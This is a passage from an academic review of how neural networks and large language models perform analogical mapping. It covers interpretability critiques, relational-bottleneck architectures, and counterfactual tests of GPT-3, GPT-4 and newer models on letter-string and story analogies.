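Networks may not store variables along straight lines, which is a reason to allow curved transformations as well as rotations. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any transformation is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, given a few conditions. The main ones are that different inputs always leave different internal states, that every layer has states leading to every output, and that the network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm's steps. A flexible enough transformation can do the algorithm's computation itself, by identifying the input from the state, working out the algorithm's answer, and choosing a new state that makes the network give that answer. The method then can't show which algorithm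 the network uses.

This happened in practice as well. One of their tasks was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is *Juana*. The algorithm had one variable, for the order of the two names. With a flexible transformation, swaps succeeded 100% of the time in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. When transformations were restricted to rotations and reflections, the fit came close to perfect only in a fully trained model.

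With random weights, however, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the data used to fit the transformation. Sutter and colleagues therefore regard generalisation as essential, and note that their theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the required transformation from limited data.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem in their 2025 reply. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense even when the transformation is contrived, because it still gives an experimenter control over the network. But they don't think every such implementation explains much. A good explanation should predict what the network does with new inputs, and for that the algorithm's variables must be in a form that the network uses. For example, a child who solves the same-or-different problem with shapes and faces by comparing relations should also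 be able to solve it with arrows. The reply is sensible, but it means that much of the evidence has to come from tests of transfer instead of from swaps.

It also leaves open how simple a transformation has to be. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear transformations can mislead. The researchers looked for the carried digit in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, as it added two-digit numbers. When the model adds 27 and 64, copying in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. A rotation combined with a linear adjustment of two dimensions reliably produced such changes. But one direction in those two dimensions only distinguished problems with a carry from problems without one, and a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by ten. The transformation had connected the two. When the researchers removed both dimensions,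 the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model hardly needed them, but not proof, because networks can compensate for missing parts.

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had described a related illusion in 2024, involving directions that don't affect later layers. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may lie partly along such directions, so an intervention that uses them isn't necessarily spurious. Sutter and colleagues think their own cases are harder to defend, because the two directions have unrelated functions. They also found a way to distinguish genuine cases from spurious ones. For subject-verb agreement, which the model they tested does compute, unaltered sentences already lay in the region that produces their own answers. In the spurious cases, unaltered sentences lay elsewhere, and only the intervention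 moved them into a region that changed the output.

Even when an algorithm genuinely fits a network, other algorithms may also fit it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the strategy of choosing an algorithm first and then searching the network for it "what-then-where", and Sutter and colleagues cite the same paper for showing that several algorithms can fit one network. Studies of analogy should therefore search the same network for both correspondences and separate labels, and compare the two accounts on interventions for which they predict different answers.

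In the water and heat experiment, the researcher would fit a simple transformation on some containers and blocks, then apply it unchanged to new names and to a different subject, such as people who lend and borrow. The same search should fail on an untrained copy of the network. Removing the correspondence state should impair answers about what the beaker corresponds to, but not answers about which block is hotter.

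## Networks designed for relational comparison

Researchers have built all or part of a mapping step into a few trained networks. The most explicit of these takes statements like those SME uses as input and outputs a mapping. Several others take pictures, reduce them to a table of similarities, and output only an answer.

### The Analogical Matching Network

In *Neural Analogical Matching*, Crouse, Nakos and colleagues (2020) trained a transformer to map analogies, using examples of correct mappings. Their Analogical Matching Network (AMN) returns correspondences and candidate inferences. They did not force its output to satisfy SME's constraints, because they wanted to find out how much of structure-mapping theory a network could learn.

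To match by structure, the network has to recognise when two statements use the same relation, whatever that relation means. It also has to distinguish individual objects while ignoring their names. AMN handles these requirements with two rewritten copies of each description. Take the earlier example in which Ann teaches Ben, Ben teaches Cal, and Ann employs Cal:

| Statement | Label graph | Signature graph |
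|---|---|---|
| Ann teaches Ben | R7(thing, thing) | ORDERED-PAIR(e1, e2) |
| Ben teaches Cal | R7(thing, thing) | ORDERED-PAIR(e2, e3) |
| Ann employs Cal | R2(thing, thing) | ORDERED-PAIR(e1, e3) |

The label graph identifies the relations but not the people, and the signature graph does the reverse. In the label graph, each relation gets a random label, which is the same in both analogs, so TEACHES is also R7 when Dee teaches Eve. A recurrent network then computes a vector for every item in each graph, working upwards from objects to statements, so that a statement's vector reflects everything the statement contains. Because the labels are random, AMN can't use the meaning of any word, and it can process relations that never occurred in its training.

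AMN filters out pairs of items unless their label vectors are within 0.00001 of each other. In the example, each analog has three people and three statements, giving 36 possible pairs. The filter keeps 14: nine pairs of people, four pairs of TEACHES statements and one pair of EMPLOYS statements. So the network doesn't have to learn that matching relations should be identical. The filter appears to be stricter than SME's rule. PRESSURE and TEMPERATURE would normally get different random labels, so the filter would rule out matching the difference in pressure with the difference in temperature.

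AMN then selects pairs one at a time until it selects a stop signal. It compares each remaining candidate with every pair it has already chosen, using a learned attention score and two dot products, one between the signature vectors of the two source items and one between those of the two target items. Signature vectors have length 1, so a dot product of 1 means two items are almost certainly the same. Suppose AMN has already chosen Ann–Dee. For the candidate Ann–Eve, the source product is 1 and the target product is lower, which means Ann would have two partners. AMN has to learn from training to avoid this combination.

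For each candidate, AMN combines the maximum, minimum and average of these comparisons into a single value, then adds the candidate with the highest value. A maximum or minimum can reveal one serious conflict, while the average reflects the fit with everything chosen so far. Like SME's greedy merging, the procedure never reverses a choice.

Crouse and colleagues generated 100,000 artificial analogies for training. For each, they built a random structure, copied it into both analogs, and added different random statements on top of each copy. The correct mapping paired the items in one copy with those in the other, with about 27 correspondences on average. Each analog had about 41 items.

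### How closely AMN reproduces SME

The researchers tested AMN on three sets of problems from earlier SME studies, with SME's mappings as the standard. The sets contained 3,405 comparisons from a visual odd-one-out task, 420 from moral decisions and 866 from geometric analogies. The random labels made AMN's output vary, so it processed each problem 16 times and returned the mapping that agreed best with the others.

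| Problems | Structural score, relative to SME's | Mappings without errors and with SME's score | Correspondences violating one-to-one | Correspondences violating parallel connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out | 95.5% | 49% | 13.1% | 13.9% |
| Moral decisions | 95.8% | 16% | 0.0% | 4.1% |
| Geometric analogies | 104.0% | 71% | 2.9% | 4.3% |

The structural scores in the first column overstate AMN's performance because Crouse and colleagues removed invalid correspondences before calculating them, and because mappings that scored above SME's compensated for others that scored below. The second column is a stricter test. Another 7% to 8% of the mappings had no errors and scored higher than SME's, and some of these may be real improvements, since SME's greedy merging can miss the best mapping. In the moral problems, few correspondences violated a constraint, but one violation makes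 a mapping invalid, and only 33% of the mappings were free of errors. Running AMN repeatedly on each problem also improved its results a lot. With one run, it matched SME's score without errors on only 2% of the moral problems.

AMN classified source items as candidate inferences with 83% to 99% accuracy. In many problems, however, every unmatched item was a candidate inference, so high accuracy is weak evidence that AMN can distinguish candidate inferences from other items. In the moral problems that also contained unmatched items that were not candidate inferences, AMN correctly rejected only 44% of them.

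Two further experiments on artificial problems show how much two parts of the design contribute. When the researchers stopped scaling the signature vectors to length 1 and retrained the network, the proportion of mappings that were error-free and had the correct score fell from 67% to 28%. Violations of the one-to-one constraint rose from 0.6% to 1.6% of correspondences, and violations of parallel connectivity from 2.1% to 12.0%. Without the signature graph, AMN produced no error-free mappings, and 92.4% of its correspondences violated the one-to-one constraint. This makes sense, because the label graph gives every person the same vector, so the network can't distinguish Ann–Dee from Ben–Dee.

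AMN shows that a transformer can learn from examples to follow structural constraints fairly well, and can apply them to descriptions from subjects absent from its training. But its designers supplied the identity rule, an easy way to check whether two items are the same, and the correct correspondences for every training example. A network trained only on answers has none of this help. Someone must also write the statements for AMN, so it doesn't address the objection that much of SME's work is already done when its inputs are written.

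### From pictures to a relation matrix

Another group of networks takes pictures as input. One of their tasks comes from a 1999 experiment by Gary Marcus and colleagues, in which seven-month-old infants heard sequences such as "ga ni ga, li na li". The infants could distinguish this pattern, ABA, from ABB even when the syllables were new. In the visual version, the first row might show a dog, a cat and a dog, and the second row a plane, a car and a blank. The network has to fill the blank by choosing the plane from four options.

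A network could solve this by discarding everything about the pictures except how similar they are to one another. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for the dog, (0.6, 0.8) for the cat, (0, 1) for the plane and (0.8, 0.6) for the car. The dot product of the dog and the cat is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, and each picture's product with itself is 1. Writing the dot products for all pairs of positions in a table gives a relation matrix:

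| Position | ABA: 1st | ABA: 2nd | ABA: 3rd | ABB: 1st | ABB: 2nd | ABB: 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2nd | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 3rd | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The plane and the car also have a dot product of 0.6, so "plane, car, plane" produces exactly the same matrix as "dog, cat, dog". A network that receives only the matrix cannot tell the two sequences apart, so anything it learns about ABA from one applies to the other. If the plane and the car had a dot product of 0.3, each 0.6 would become 0.3 but the 1s would not change. The matrix therefore contains some information about the objects, since it includes how similar A is to B, but the pattern depends only on where the 1s are.

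Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023) use the term "relational bottleneck" for any mechanism that lets only relations pass from perception to later reasoning. Their paper, *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, reviews three networks with such a mechanism.

### Three networks with a relational bottleneck

Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, introduced the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN), which processes pictures one at a time. An encoder computes a vector for each picture and stores it in memory next to a tag, a second vector written by a separate controller network. If a picture of a dog appears a second time, its vector matches the stored dog vector, and the memory returns the tag stored beside it.

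The controller receives only these tags and a number for the quality of each match. For "dog, cat, dog", it gets a poor match when the cat appears and a good match with the first tag when the dog returns. "Plane, car, plane" gives the same sequence of matches. In a related task, the tag that the controller wrote for each of the first three pictures was almost the same whether or not the picture had appeared in training. The tags functioned as variables, with meanings like "first picture" and "second picture".

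Kerg, Mittal and colleagues (2022) simplified the ESBN by removing its memory and controller in *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*. Their network, CoRelNet (Compositional Relational Network), computes the whole relation matrix at once, normalises each row, and passes the result to a small standard network that chooses the answer. The ESBN in effect computes the same matrix row by row, as each new picture arrives.

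The Abstractor, from Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, puts the bottleneck inside a transformer. It computes queries and keys from the objects, as ordinary attention does, but replaces the values with what its designers call symbols, which identify an object, for example by its position, without describing it. Leaving out normalisation and using the picture vectors themselves as queries and keys, the two operations give the first dog in "dog, cat, dog":

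- ordinary attention: 1 × value(dog) + 0.6 × value(cat) + 1 × value(dog)
- Abstractor: 1 × symbol(1st) + 0.6 × symbol(2nd) + 1 × symbol(3rd)

The first sum changes if planes and cars replace the dogs and cats, but the second does not.

### Learning from two pictures

Webb, Sinha and Cohen used 100 small images of typographic characters and withheld most of them from training. In the hardest condition, each network trained on problems made from two or five images and was then tested on 10,000 problems made entirely from the others. The networks were given three tasks besides the identity rules just described. In same–different, the network decides whether two images are the same. In relational match-to-sample, it chooses which of two pairs shows the same relation as a given pair, either "same" or "different". In distribution-of-three, two rows should contain the same three images in any order,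 and the network chooses the one missing from the second row.

| Task | Characters in training | Training problems | Chance | ESBN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same–different | 2 | 4 | 50% | 100% | 72% |
| Relational match-to-sample | 5 | 480 | 50% | 95% | 80% |
| Distribution-of-three | 5 | 360 | 25% | 99.7% | 32% |
| Identity rules | 5 | 8,640 | 25% | 99% | 67% |

With all 100 characters in the training set, the transformer scored between 89% and 100%. It could learn the tasks, but what it learned depended on the pictures.

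Every network in the table also used a normalisation step, without which the ESBN stayed at chance on same–different. For each position in the picture vectors, this step subtracts the average value across the pictures in the problem and divides by the spread of those values. With two pictures, values of 1 and 9 become −1 and +1. Values of 5.00 and 5.02 also become −1 and +1, while equal values both become 0. Normalisation therefore helps by making any difference, however small, look like a large one. It isn't sufficient by itself, since the transformer used it too.

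Kerg and colleagues tested the bottleneck more directly by giving the final stage the picture vectors as well as the relation matrix. Accuracy on unseen pictures fell. CoRelNet also transferred to some unseen patterns. After training on triplets such as AAA and ABA, it was nearly perfect at matching triplets of the forms ABC and AAB. With rows of four pictures, its accuracy fell when the training problems left out both ABAA and ABAB, but not when they left out only one.

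The Abstractor's tests mostly concern a different kind of generalisation. In one, Altabaa and colleagues assigned a ranking to 64 random vectors and trained networks on half of the 4,096 ordered pairs. The Abstractor learned to judge unseen pairs of objects that had appeared in training. The test had to reuse those objects because a new random vector gives no clue to its rank. In another test, they trained networks to sort ten objects drawn from a set of 48, using between 100 and 3,000 examples. The Abstractor needed far fewer examples than a transformer, and replacing its bottleneck with ordinary attention removed this advantage. Training on one ordering also helped the Abstractor, but not the transformer, learn a related ordering faster.

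### The case for the bottleneck

The theoretical argument for the bottleneck is about how many examples a network needs. In their review, Webb and colleagues start from a general measure of a good internal representation Z of an input X, when the aim is to predict an answer Y. The best Z minimises

I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The first term penalises Z for retaining details of the input, the second rewards it for retaining what predicts the answer, and β sets the balance. This is hard to optimise directly for something like images. But if a task is purely relational, meaning that the relations among the objects are enough to determine the answer, a network restricted to relations has far fewer possible solutions to search, and a correct one is still among them.

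The argument depends on knowing in advance that the task is relational. The experimenters knew this about the character tasks because they had designed them to be relational. Altabaa and colleagues classify language understanding as only partly relational. For mathematics problems such as expanding polynomials, they gave the final stage both the Abstractor's output and ordinary representations of the text. This version learned faster than a transformer of about the same size on all five types of problem, but it no longer had a strict bottleneck.

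Webb and colleagues also argue that the bottleneck makes learning more humanlike. Children learn to count out one object, then two, and so on, but at around five they begin to master larger numbers quickly. In a simulation of this task, the ESBN sped up in a similar way. A transformer took about as long to learn each new number as the one before, and an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, took longer and longer. Their review also notes that children usually need fewer than about 20 examples to learn a relational task, while standard networks need thousands. The ESBN needed only four same–different problems, but it went through them 100 times.

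### Same objects or identical images

Most of the relations in these tasks are versions of "same" and "different". Puebla and Bowers (2024), in *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, argue that the ESBN has not learned even these in a general sense. They trained it on pairs of drawn shapes. When each shape was in the centre of its image, which made two images of the same shape identical in every pixel, the ESBN learned the task quickly and transferred perfectly to 13 new kinds of shape. When the shapes were at random positions, it couldn't learn the task at all.

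They then showed the trained networks an image of random noise and a copy of it. The networks gave a probability of almost 1 that the images were the same, but when the researchers inverted a single pixel in the copy, the probability fell to almost 0. The normalisation step is a likely reason, because it enlarges tiny differences. The ESBN compares vectors by a graded measure, yet in this test it behaved as if it applied a strict identity rule.

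Training had also left the ESBN's encoder essentially unchanged. Similarly, in the original ESBN paper, the network did about as well with a random, untrained encoder. Webb and colleagues took this as a strength, because it suggests that the learned rules work however the objects are encoded. Puebla and Bowers took it as evidence that the network relied on a shortcut, because any encoder gives identical images identical vectors, which leaves nothing to learn about sameness. Both interpretations fit the data, since the controller did learn a rule that works for new objects, but the relation it applied the rule to was available before training.

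Kerg and colleagues had already found that a random encoder no longer worked when they gave each picture a distracting background colour and asked about shape alone. Even trained encoders often needed a strong penalty on their representations to ignore the colours.

Webb and others replied that the ESBN assumes another system has already separated the objects from the background, and in 2023 they added such a system. Their new model, Object-Centric Relational Abstraction, has separate vectors for what an object looks like and where it is, and it compares only the appearance vectors. Puebla and Bowers tested this model too. They trained it on one kind of shape and measured its average accuracy on 13 others, with ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, for comparison:

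| Task | Object-Centric Relational Abstraction | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two shapes matches a third? | 83.4% | 65.1% |
| Are two shapes the same? | 73.9% | 68.9% |
| Do two pairs show the same relation? | 65.4% | 66.3% |
| Which of two pairs shows the same relation as a third? | 62.5% | 62.6% |

Chance is 50% throughout. The model has a clear advantage in matching shapes but none in matching relations, which is what matters for analogy. These averages don't show where the errors come from. The encoder may have given two different but unfamiliar shapes nearly the same vector, in which case no method of comparison could have distinguished them. Whatever the source, the bottleneck didn't produce a concept of sameness that works for every shape. *Slot Abstractors* (2024) combines the Abstractor with a similar system for separating objects, and the computation it requires grows with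 the square of the number of objects.

### Relations other than sameness

A plain dot product can't represent a relation such as "greater than", because a · b equals b · a. In the ranking test, the standard CoRelNet learned nothing. It succeeded once Altabaa and colleagues gave it separate transformations for the first and second objects, which the Abstractor has by default. This result answers the criticism that a relational bottleneck can detect only sameness.

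When the relation is sameness, however, separate transformations are a disadvantage. Kerg and colleagues found that using them greatly reduced accuracy on unseen objects. A network could learn to make the two transformations equal, but theirs did not. Altabaa and colleagues themselves forced the two to be equal when they applied the Abstractor to the card game SET, in which three cards form a set if each of four attributes is either the same on all three cards or different on all three. So the designer still decides in advance which type of relation the network should find, much as the designers of CogSketch choose its vocabulary.

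A symmetric product scores identical objects higher than different ones when their vectors have equal length, but not always when the lengths differ. For example, (1, 0) scores 1 with itself and 2 with (2, 0). The usual explanation of why sameness needs a symmetric product is therefore not quite right, because it omits this condition. Kerg and colleagues, for instance, write that the product always scores identical objects higher.

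### Comparing positions

A deeper objection is that the identity-rules task does not require mapping. CoRelNet receives nine pictures (three in the first row, two in the second and four options), so its matrix has 81 cells. The final stage can learn a rule such as "if the first and third pictures are the same, choose the option that is the same as the fourth picture". This gives the correct answer for ABA without any search for correspondences, because the layout already pairs the first picture with the fourth and the second with the fifth. The layout of a four-term analogy also supplies the correspondences.

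Comparing relation matrices cell by cell works only if the objects are already in corresponding order. Suppose the source has the pattern ABA and the target has AAB, and write 1 for "same" and 0 for "different":

| Pair of positions | Source (ABA) | Target (AAB) | Target with 2nd and 3rd objects swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1st and 3rd | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2nd and 3rd | 0 | 0 | 0 |

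The squared differences between corresponding cells add up to 2. After the swap they add up to 0, so a program that searched for the best mapping, as ABSURDIST does, would find a perfect match. Searching would be wrong for identity rules, because order is part of the pattern, but in most analogies the order in which someone lists the elements is irrelevant. A network could learn to recognise all six orders of three objects from examples, but with more objects there are soon too many orders to learn this way.

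The other tasks don't require a relational mapping either. In relational match-to-sample, the two members of a pair are interchangeable, so there are no roles to match. Distribution-of-three requires the network to match pictures across rows regardless of their order, but it can do this by appearance, matching each picture to its exact copy. Mapping an analogy often requires overriding matches in appearance.

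In their review, Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the work focuses mainly on sameness and that its relation to analogical mapping is still to be established. They suggest that representing inputs as patterns of similarity, as a bottleneck does, might encourage a network to learn a mapping algorithm. This is reasonable, since ABSURDIST and Gromov-Wasserstein matching both start from input like a relation matrix. But none of the three networks has a built-in step that searches for the best pairing, and none of these tests would show whether a network had learned one.

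Higher-order relations are easier to add, because the output of one bottleneck can be the input of another, which then compares relations with relations. *Learning Hierarchical Relational Representations through Relational Convolutions* (Altabaa and Lafferty, 2023) describes a network that alternates layers that compute dot products with layers that combine them, in a way Altabaa and Lafferty liken to moving an image filter over patches of a picture. The network did well on relational games, a set of visual puzzles. Unlike CoRelNet, it isn't limited to relations between pairs. But it compares groups of objects with learned filters, which is different from aligning two new situations with each other.

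### Relational attention in language models

The Abstractor uses a single number as both a relation and an attention weight. *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures* (Altabaa and Lafferty, 2024) presents the Dual Attention Transformer, which uses attention scores to select objects and computes the relations to them separately. It also keeps ordinary attention for information about the objects.

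This made it practical to test relational attention on ordinary text, where a strict bottleneck would discard too much. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes the benefit so far as modest. For models with about 350 million parameters, perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, fell by 5%, from 16.94 to 16.09. The improvement was smaller for larger models. The paper notes that these tests didn't examine how the relational component affects generalisation in language. The gain on analogies could still be larger than the gain in predicting text, because few words in ordinary text depend on an abstract pattern.

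Perhaps the gain is small because ordinary transformers learn something similar by themselves. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies attention heads (the parallel units within each attention layer) that implement what it calls an emergent version of the Abstractor. If so, a bottleneck may let a network learn from fewer examples without giving it an ability it could not otherwise acquire.

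## What language models' answers reveal about how they solve analogies

Ordinary language models have no built-in relational bottleneck and, unlike Crouse and colleagues' AMN, aren't trained on correct mappings. They still answer many analogy problems correctly. To learn how, researchers have studied the models' errors and how their answers change when the names, order or wording of a problem change.

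### GPT-3 and college students

The GPT-3 study by Webb and colleagues, published in 2023, started much of the current debate. It compared the model with people, mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on four kinds of problem:

| Task | What the solver does | People tested | GPT-3 against the average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit matrices | Fill the empty cell in a 3 × 3 grid of digits | 40 | Better |
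| Letter strings | Given that a b c d changes to a b c e, change i j k l in the same way | 57 | Better |
| Four-term analogies | Choose the missing fourth word | 57 on the main test | As good or better on three of four tests |
| Stories | Choose which of two stories is the better analogy to a third | 54 | Worse |

Webb and colleagues based the digit matrices on Raven's matrices but invented them for the study, so GPT-3 could not have memorised the answers. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) confirmed the effects on this task with Mixtral-8x7B, a model that anyone can download.

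The pattern of errors is more relevant than average accuracy to how GPT-3 solves analogies. Across 41 types of letter-string problem, GPT-3's accuracy correlated with the students' at 0.7, so both tended to do worse on the same types. In some of the matrix problems, one column contained all the digits from the other two. Both GPT-3 and the students did worse on these when corresponding digits appeared in different positions. Webb and colleagues had predicted this for a solver that uses mapping, because matching positions are an extra clue about which digits correspond.

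The effect was much larger for GPT-3, though. Moving the digits cut the odds of a correct answer to about 52% of their former value for students and 6% for GPT-3. A solver who started at 80% correct would fall to about 68% with the students' reduction and 19% with GPT-3's. GPT-3 therefore relied much more on position, which suggests that it often matched digits by their place in the text.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, offer another explanation for the similar errors that people and language models make. People probably publish fewer solutions to problems they find hard. A model that learned from published solutions would then do worse on those problems too, regardless of how it solves them.

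GPT-3 did worst on the stories. They came from the 1993 study by Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, so the right choice depended on matching causal relations, not just events. GPT-3 usually chose correctly when the characters and objects were also similar. When they were different, it did not reliably beat chance, whereas 15 of the 54 students chose correctly every time. These distant comparisons matter most in structure-mapping theory. GPT-4 did better on them, with 27 correct answers out of 36.

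GPT-3 could also name correspondences when asked. After reading about the general and the fortress, it solved the tumour problem and paired the general with the doctor and the army with the rays. That analogy has been in print since 1980, so GPT-3 may have recalled it. In another test, it named the main correspondences between a story about a genie moving jewels and a problem about moving gumballs between two bowls, but its plans for moving the gumballs made no mechanical sense. Naming correspondences on request doesn't show that a model used them to reach its solution.

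### A shuffled alphabet

Letter-string puzzles are common online, and the ordinary alphabet is far more common. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) describes a way to distinguish general procedures from habits by keeping the task but changing its usual conditions, for example by doing arithmetic in base 9. A general procedure should work about as well as before. Hodel and West applied this idea to letter strings by shuffling the alphabet. Their new order starts with x y l k w b f z t, continues with n j r q a h v g m and ends with u o p d i c s e.

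In one of their problems, x y l k changes to x y l b, and the solver has to change t n j r in the same way. In the new alphabet, *b* comes two places after *k*. The letter two places after *r* is *a*, so the answer is t n j a. Other answers would point to other procedures:

| Answer | A procedure that produces it |
|---|---|
| t n j a | Move the last letter two places along the new alphabet |
| t n j q | Move it one place along the new alphabet |
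| t n j t | Move it two places along the ordinary alphabet |
| t n j b | Replace the last letter with *b* |

The last answer is not strictly a mistake, because the example allows that rule. Hodel and West followed Webb and colleagues in counting only the more abstract answer as correct.

GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six problem types, including this one, while 121 students did about as well as with the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3 remained accurate at removing a repeated letter and sorting letters. Hodel and West point out that both tasks require only letters already in the problem.

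Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, varied the alphabet more systematically, shuffling between 2 and 20 letters and making up alphabets of symbols. Across all versions, people averaged 75% accuracy, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People's accuracy hardly depended on the alphabet, but the models' accuracy fell as the alphabets became less familiar. GPT-4 could almost always name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabets, so it had not simply misunderstood the instructions.

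People and the models also made different kinds of errors. About 39% of people's errors followed an alternative rule that fit the example, such as replacing the last letter with *b*, compared with 22% of GPT-4's errors and 6% of GPT-3's. More than 30% of each model's errors used a rule that contradicted the example, compared with about 15% of people's.

These results show that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had no procedure for answering directly that worked equally well in any alphabet. They provide less evidence about mapping, because position supplies the correspondences in the problem above, just as the format of a four-term analogy does. The first letter corresponds to the first, the second to the second, and so on. The new alphabet changes the relation that the solver has to compute.

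Some of the harder problems do require mapping. If the target is l k j i, the last letter of the source corresponds to the first letter of the target. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) includes such reversals among six ways of making the target differ from the source. On problems with one of these differences, people averaged 36% and GPT-4 averaged 27%, a much smaller gap than on the simple problems.

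### Whether counting was the obstacle

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabet tested counting. A solver has to work out positions in an unfamiliar list to find that *b* comes two places after *k*, and language models of the time were bad at counting. GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the shuffled problems when it answered directly. It was right only 10.8% of the time when asked how far apart two letters were.

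Webb and colleagues then used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. It used code to look up the letters' positions, and its accuracy rose to about the same as people's. When they told it not to run code, it scored 22.5%, so code was responsible for the improvement. Reasoning in writing without code also helped, but less. They got similar results with code on a newly shuffled alphabet, which is evidence against GPT-4 having memorised the published problems.

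Once the positions were available as numbers, GPT-4 usually found the rule and applied it to the new string, so its earlier failure did not come from a general inability to find the rule. But the code also turned the unfamiliar alphabet into the counting numbers, a much more familiar sequence. Webb and colleagues compare this to the way people solve a new problem by redescribing it. Lewis and Mitchell object that a solver doesn't need to know that *b* is the sixth letter in the new alphabet, only to understand which letters come before or after others. They had designed the new alphabets to test that understanding.

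Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, provide evidence that counting was not the only obstacle. They gave short problems to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models, in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols:

| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
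| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o did much better than the children on analogies in the Latin alphabet and much worse on those with symbols. Claude 3.5 could find neighbouring letters or symbols about equally well in all three lists, yet its accuracy on the analogies fell, so it went wrong in combining the steps or choosing the rule. The models could answer in at most ten tokens (words or pieces of words), which left no room to reason in writing.

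### Changes in layout, order and wording

Other changes to the problems require no counting. In the original digit matrices, the empty cell was always at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell moved it, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could identify the empty cell, and replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected its accuracy. Its accuracy probably fell because a model trained to continue text is better at supplying the last item than an earlier one. People seem to have used the relations in the grid whichever cell was empty.

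Lewis and Mitchell also repeated the distant-story test. GPT-4 chose correctly for all 18 stories when the right answer came first, but for only 13 when it came second. People scored 78% in either order. The correct stories often resembled the source story sentence by sentence, so Lewis and Mitchell rewrote them to remove this clue. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%, and people's from 78% to 70%. Eighteen stories are too few to show that GPT-4 depended on the wording more than people did.

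In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024), Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues tested 194 people and several models on lists that pair words with symbols. In a simple problem, *square* goes with C C C, *rectangle* with c c c and *circle* with C C, and the expected answer for *oval* is c c. When Musker and colleagues removed the words, people and GPT-4 still gave the expected answer about 90% of the time, so it's possible to succeed without comparing the symbols with the words.

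A harder version prevents this shortcut:

| Word | Symbols |
|---|---|
| pants | H # H |
| glove | X # X |
| torso | V |
| foot | Z |
| head | M |
| shirt | V # V |
| hat | ? |

*Shirt* and *torso* show that a piece of clothing is written as the symbol of the body part it covers, repeated with # in between. A hat covers the head, so the answer is M # M. Someone who looked only at the symbols would have no reason to prefer M # M to H, X or Z # Z, and would guess right a quarter of the time. People and Claude 3 gave the expected answer about 70% of the time, while GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B gave it about 35% of the time.

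This is better evidence of mapping than the shuffled alphabet. The corresponding words are not in matching positions, so Claude 3 can't have answered just by completing the pattern of symbols. However, *hat* is strongly associated with *head*, so a model could find the right body part by association and copy the format of *shirt*. A stricter test would include another word that is as closely associated with *hat* as *head* is, but related to it in a different way.

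Claude 3 also differed from people on some variations of the simple problems. Reordering the lines lowered the accuracy of all three leading models but not of people. When the words were unrelated, people mostly ignored them and their accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points, while Claude 3's fell by about 50 and GPT-4's by about 60. But an irrelevant extra line lowered accuracy equally for people and models, and people were also misled when only the last word broke the pattern.

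In a second set of problems, the symbols reflected properties of the things named, such as whether an animal is a mammal or how many legs it has. Claude 3 did about as well as people on every version. GPT-4 did well with categories but poorly when it had to produce the right number of symbols, which fits the view that it was weak at counting.

Some tests require a model to match the elements of two situations. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) cites a benchmark of more than 400 scientific analogies on which GPT-4 and related models often chose structurally wrong answers, and concludes that they did not enforce one-to-one mapping. Wrong answers alone don't establish this, because a model can match elements wrongly while using each partner only once. Counting how often a model gives two elements the same partner would test the claim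 more directly.

### Scores in 2026

The models in these experiments are all at least two years old. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave the shuffled-alphabet problems from Webb and colleagues' reply to five newer models. The columns show how far apart the relevant letters were in the alphabet:

| Model | One place | Two places |
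|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

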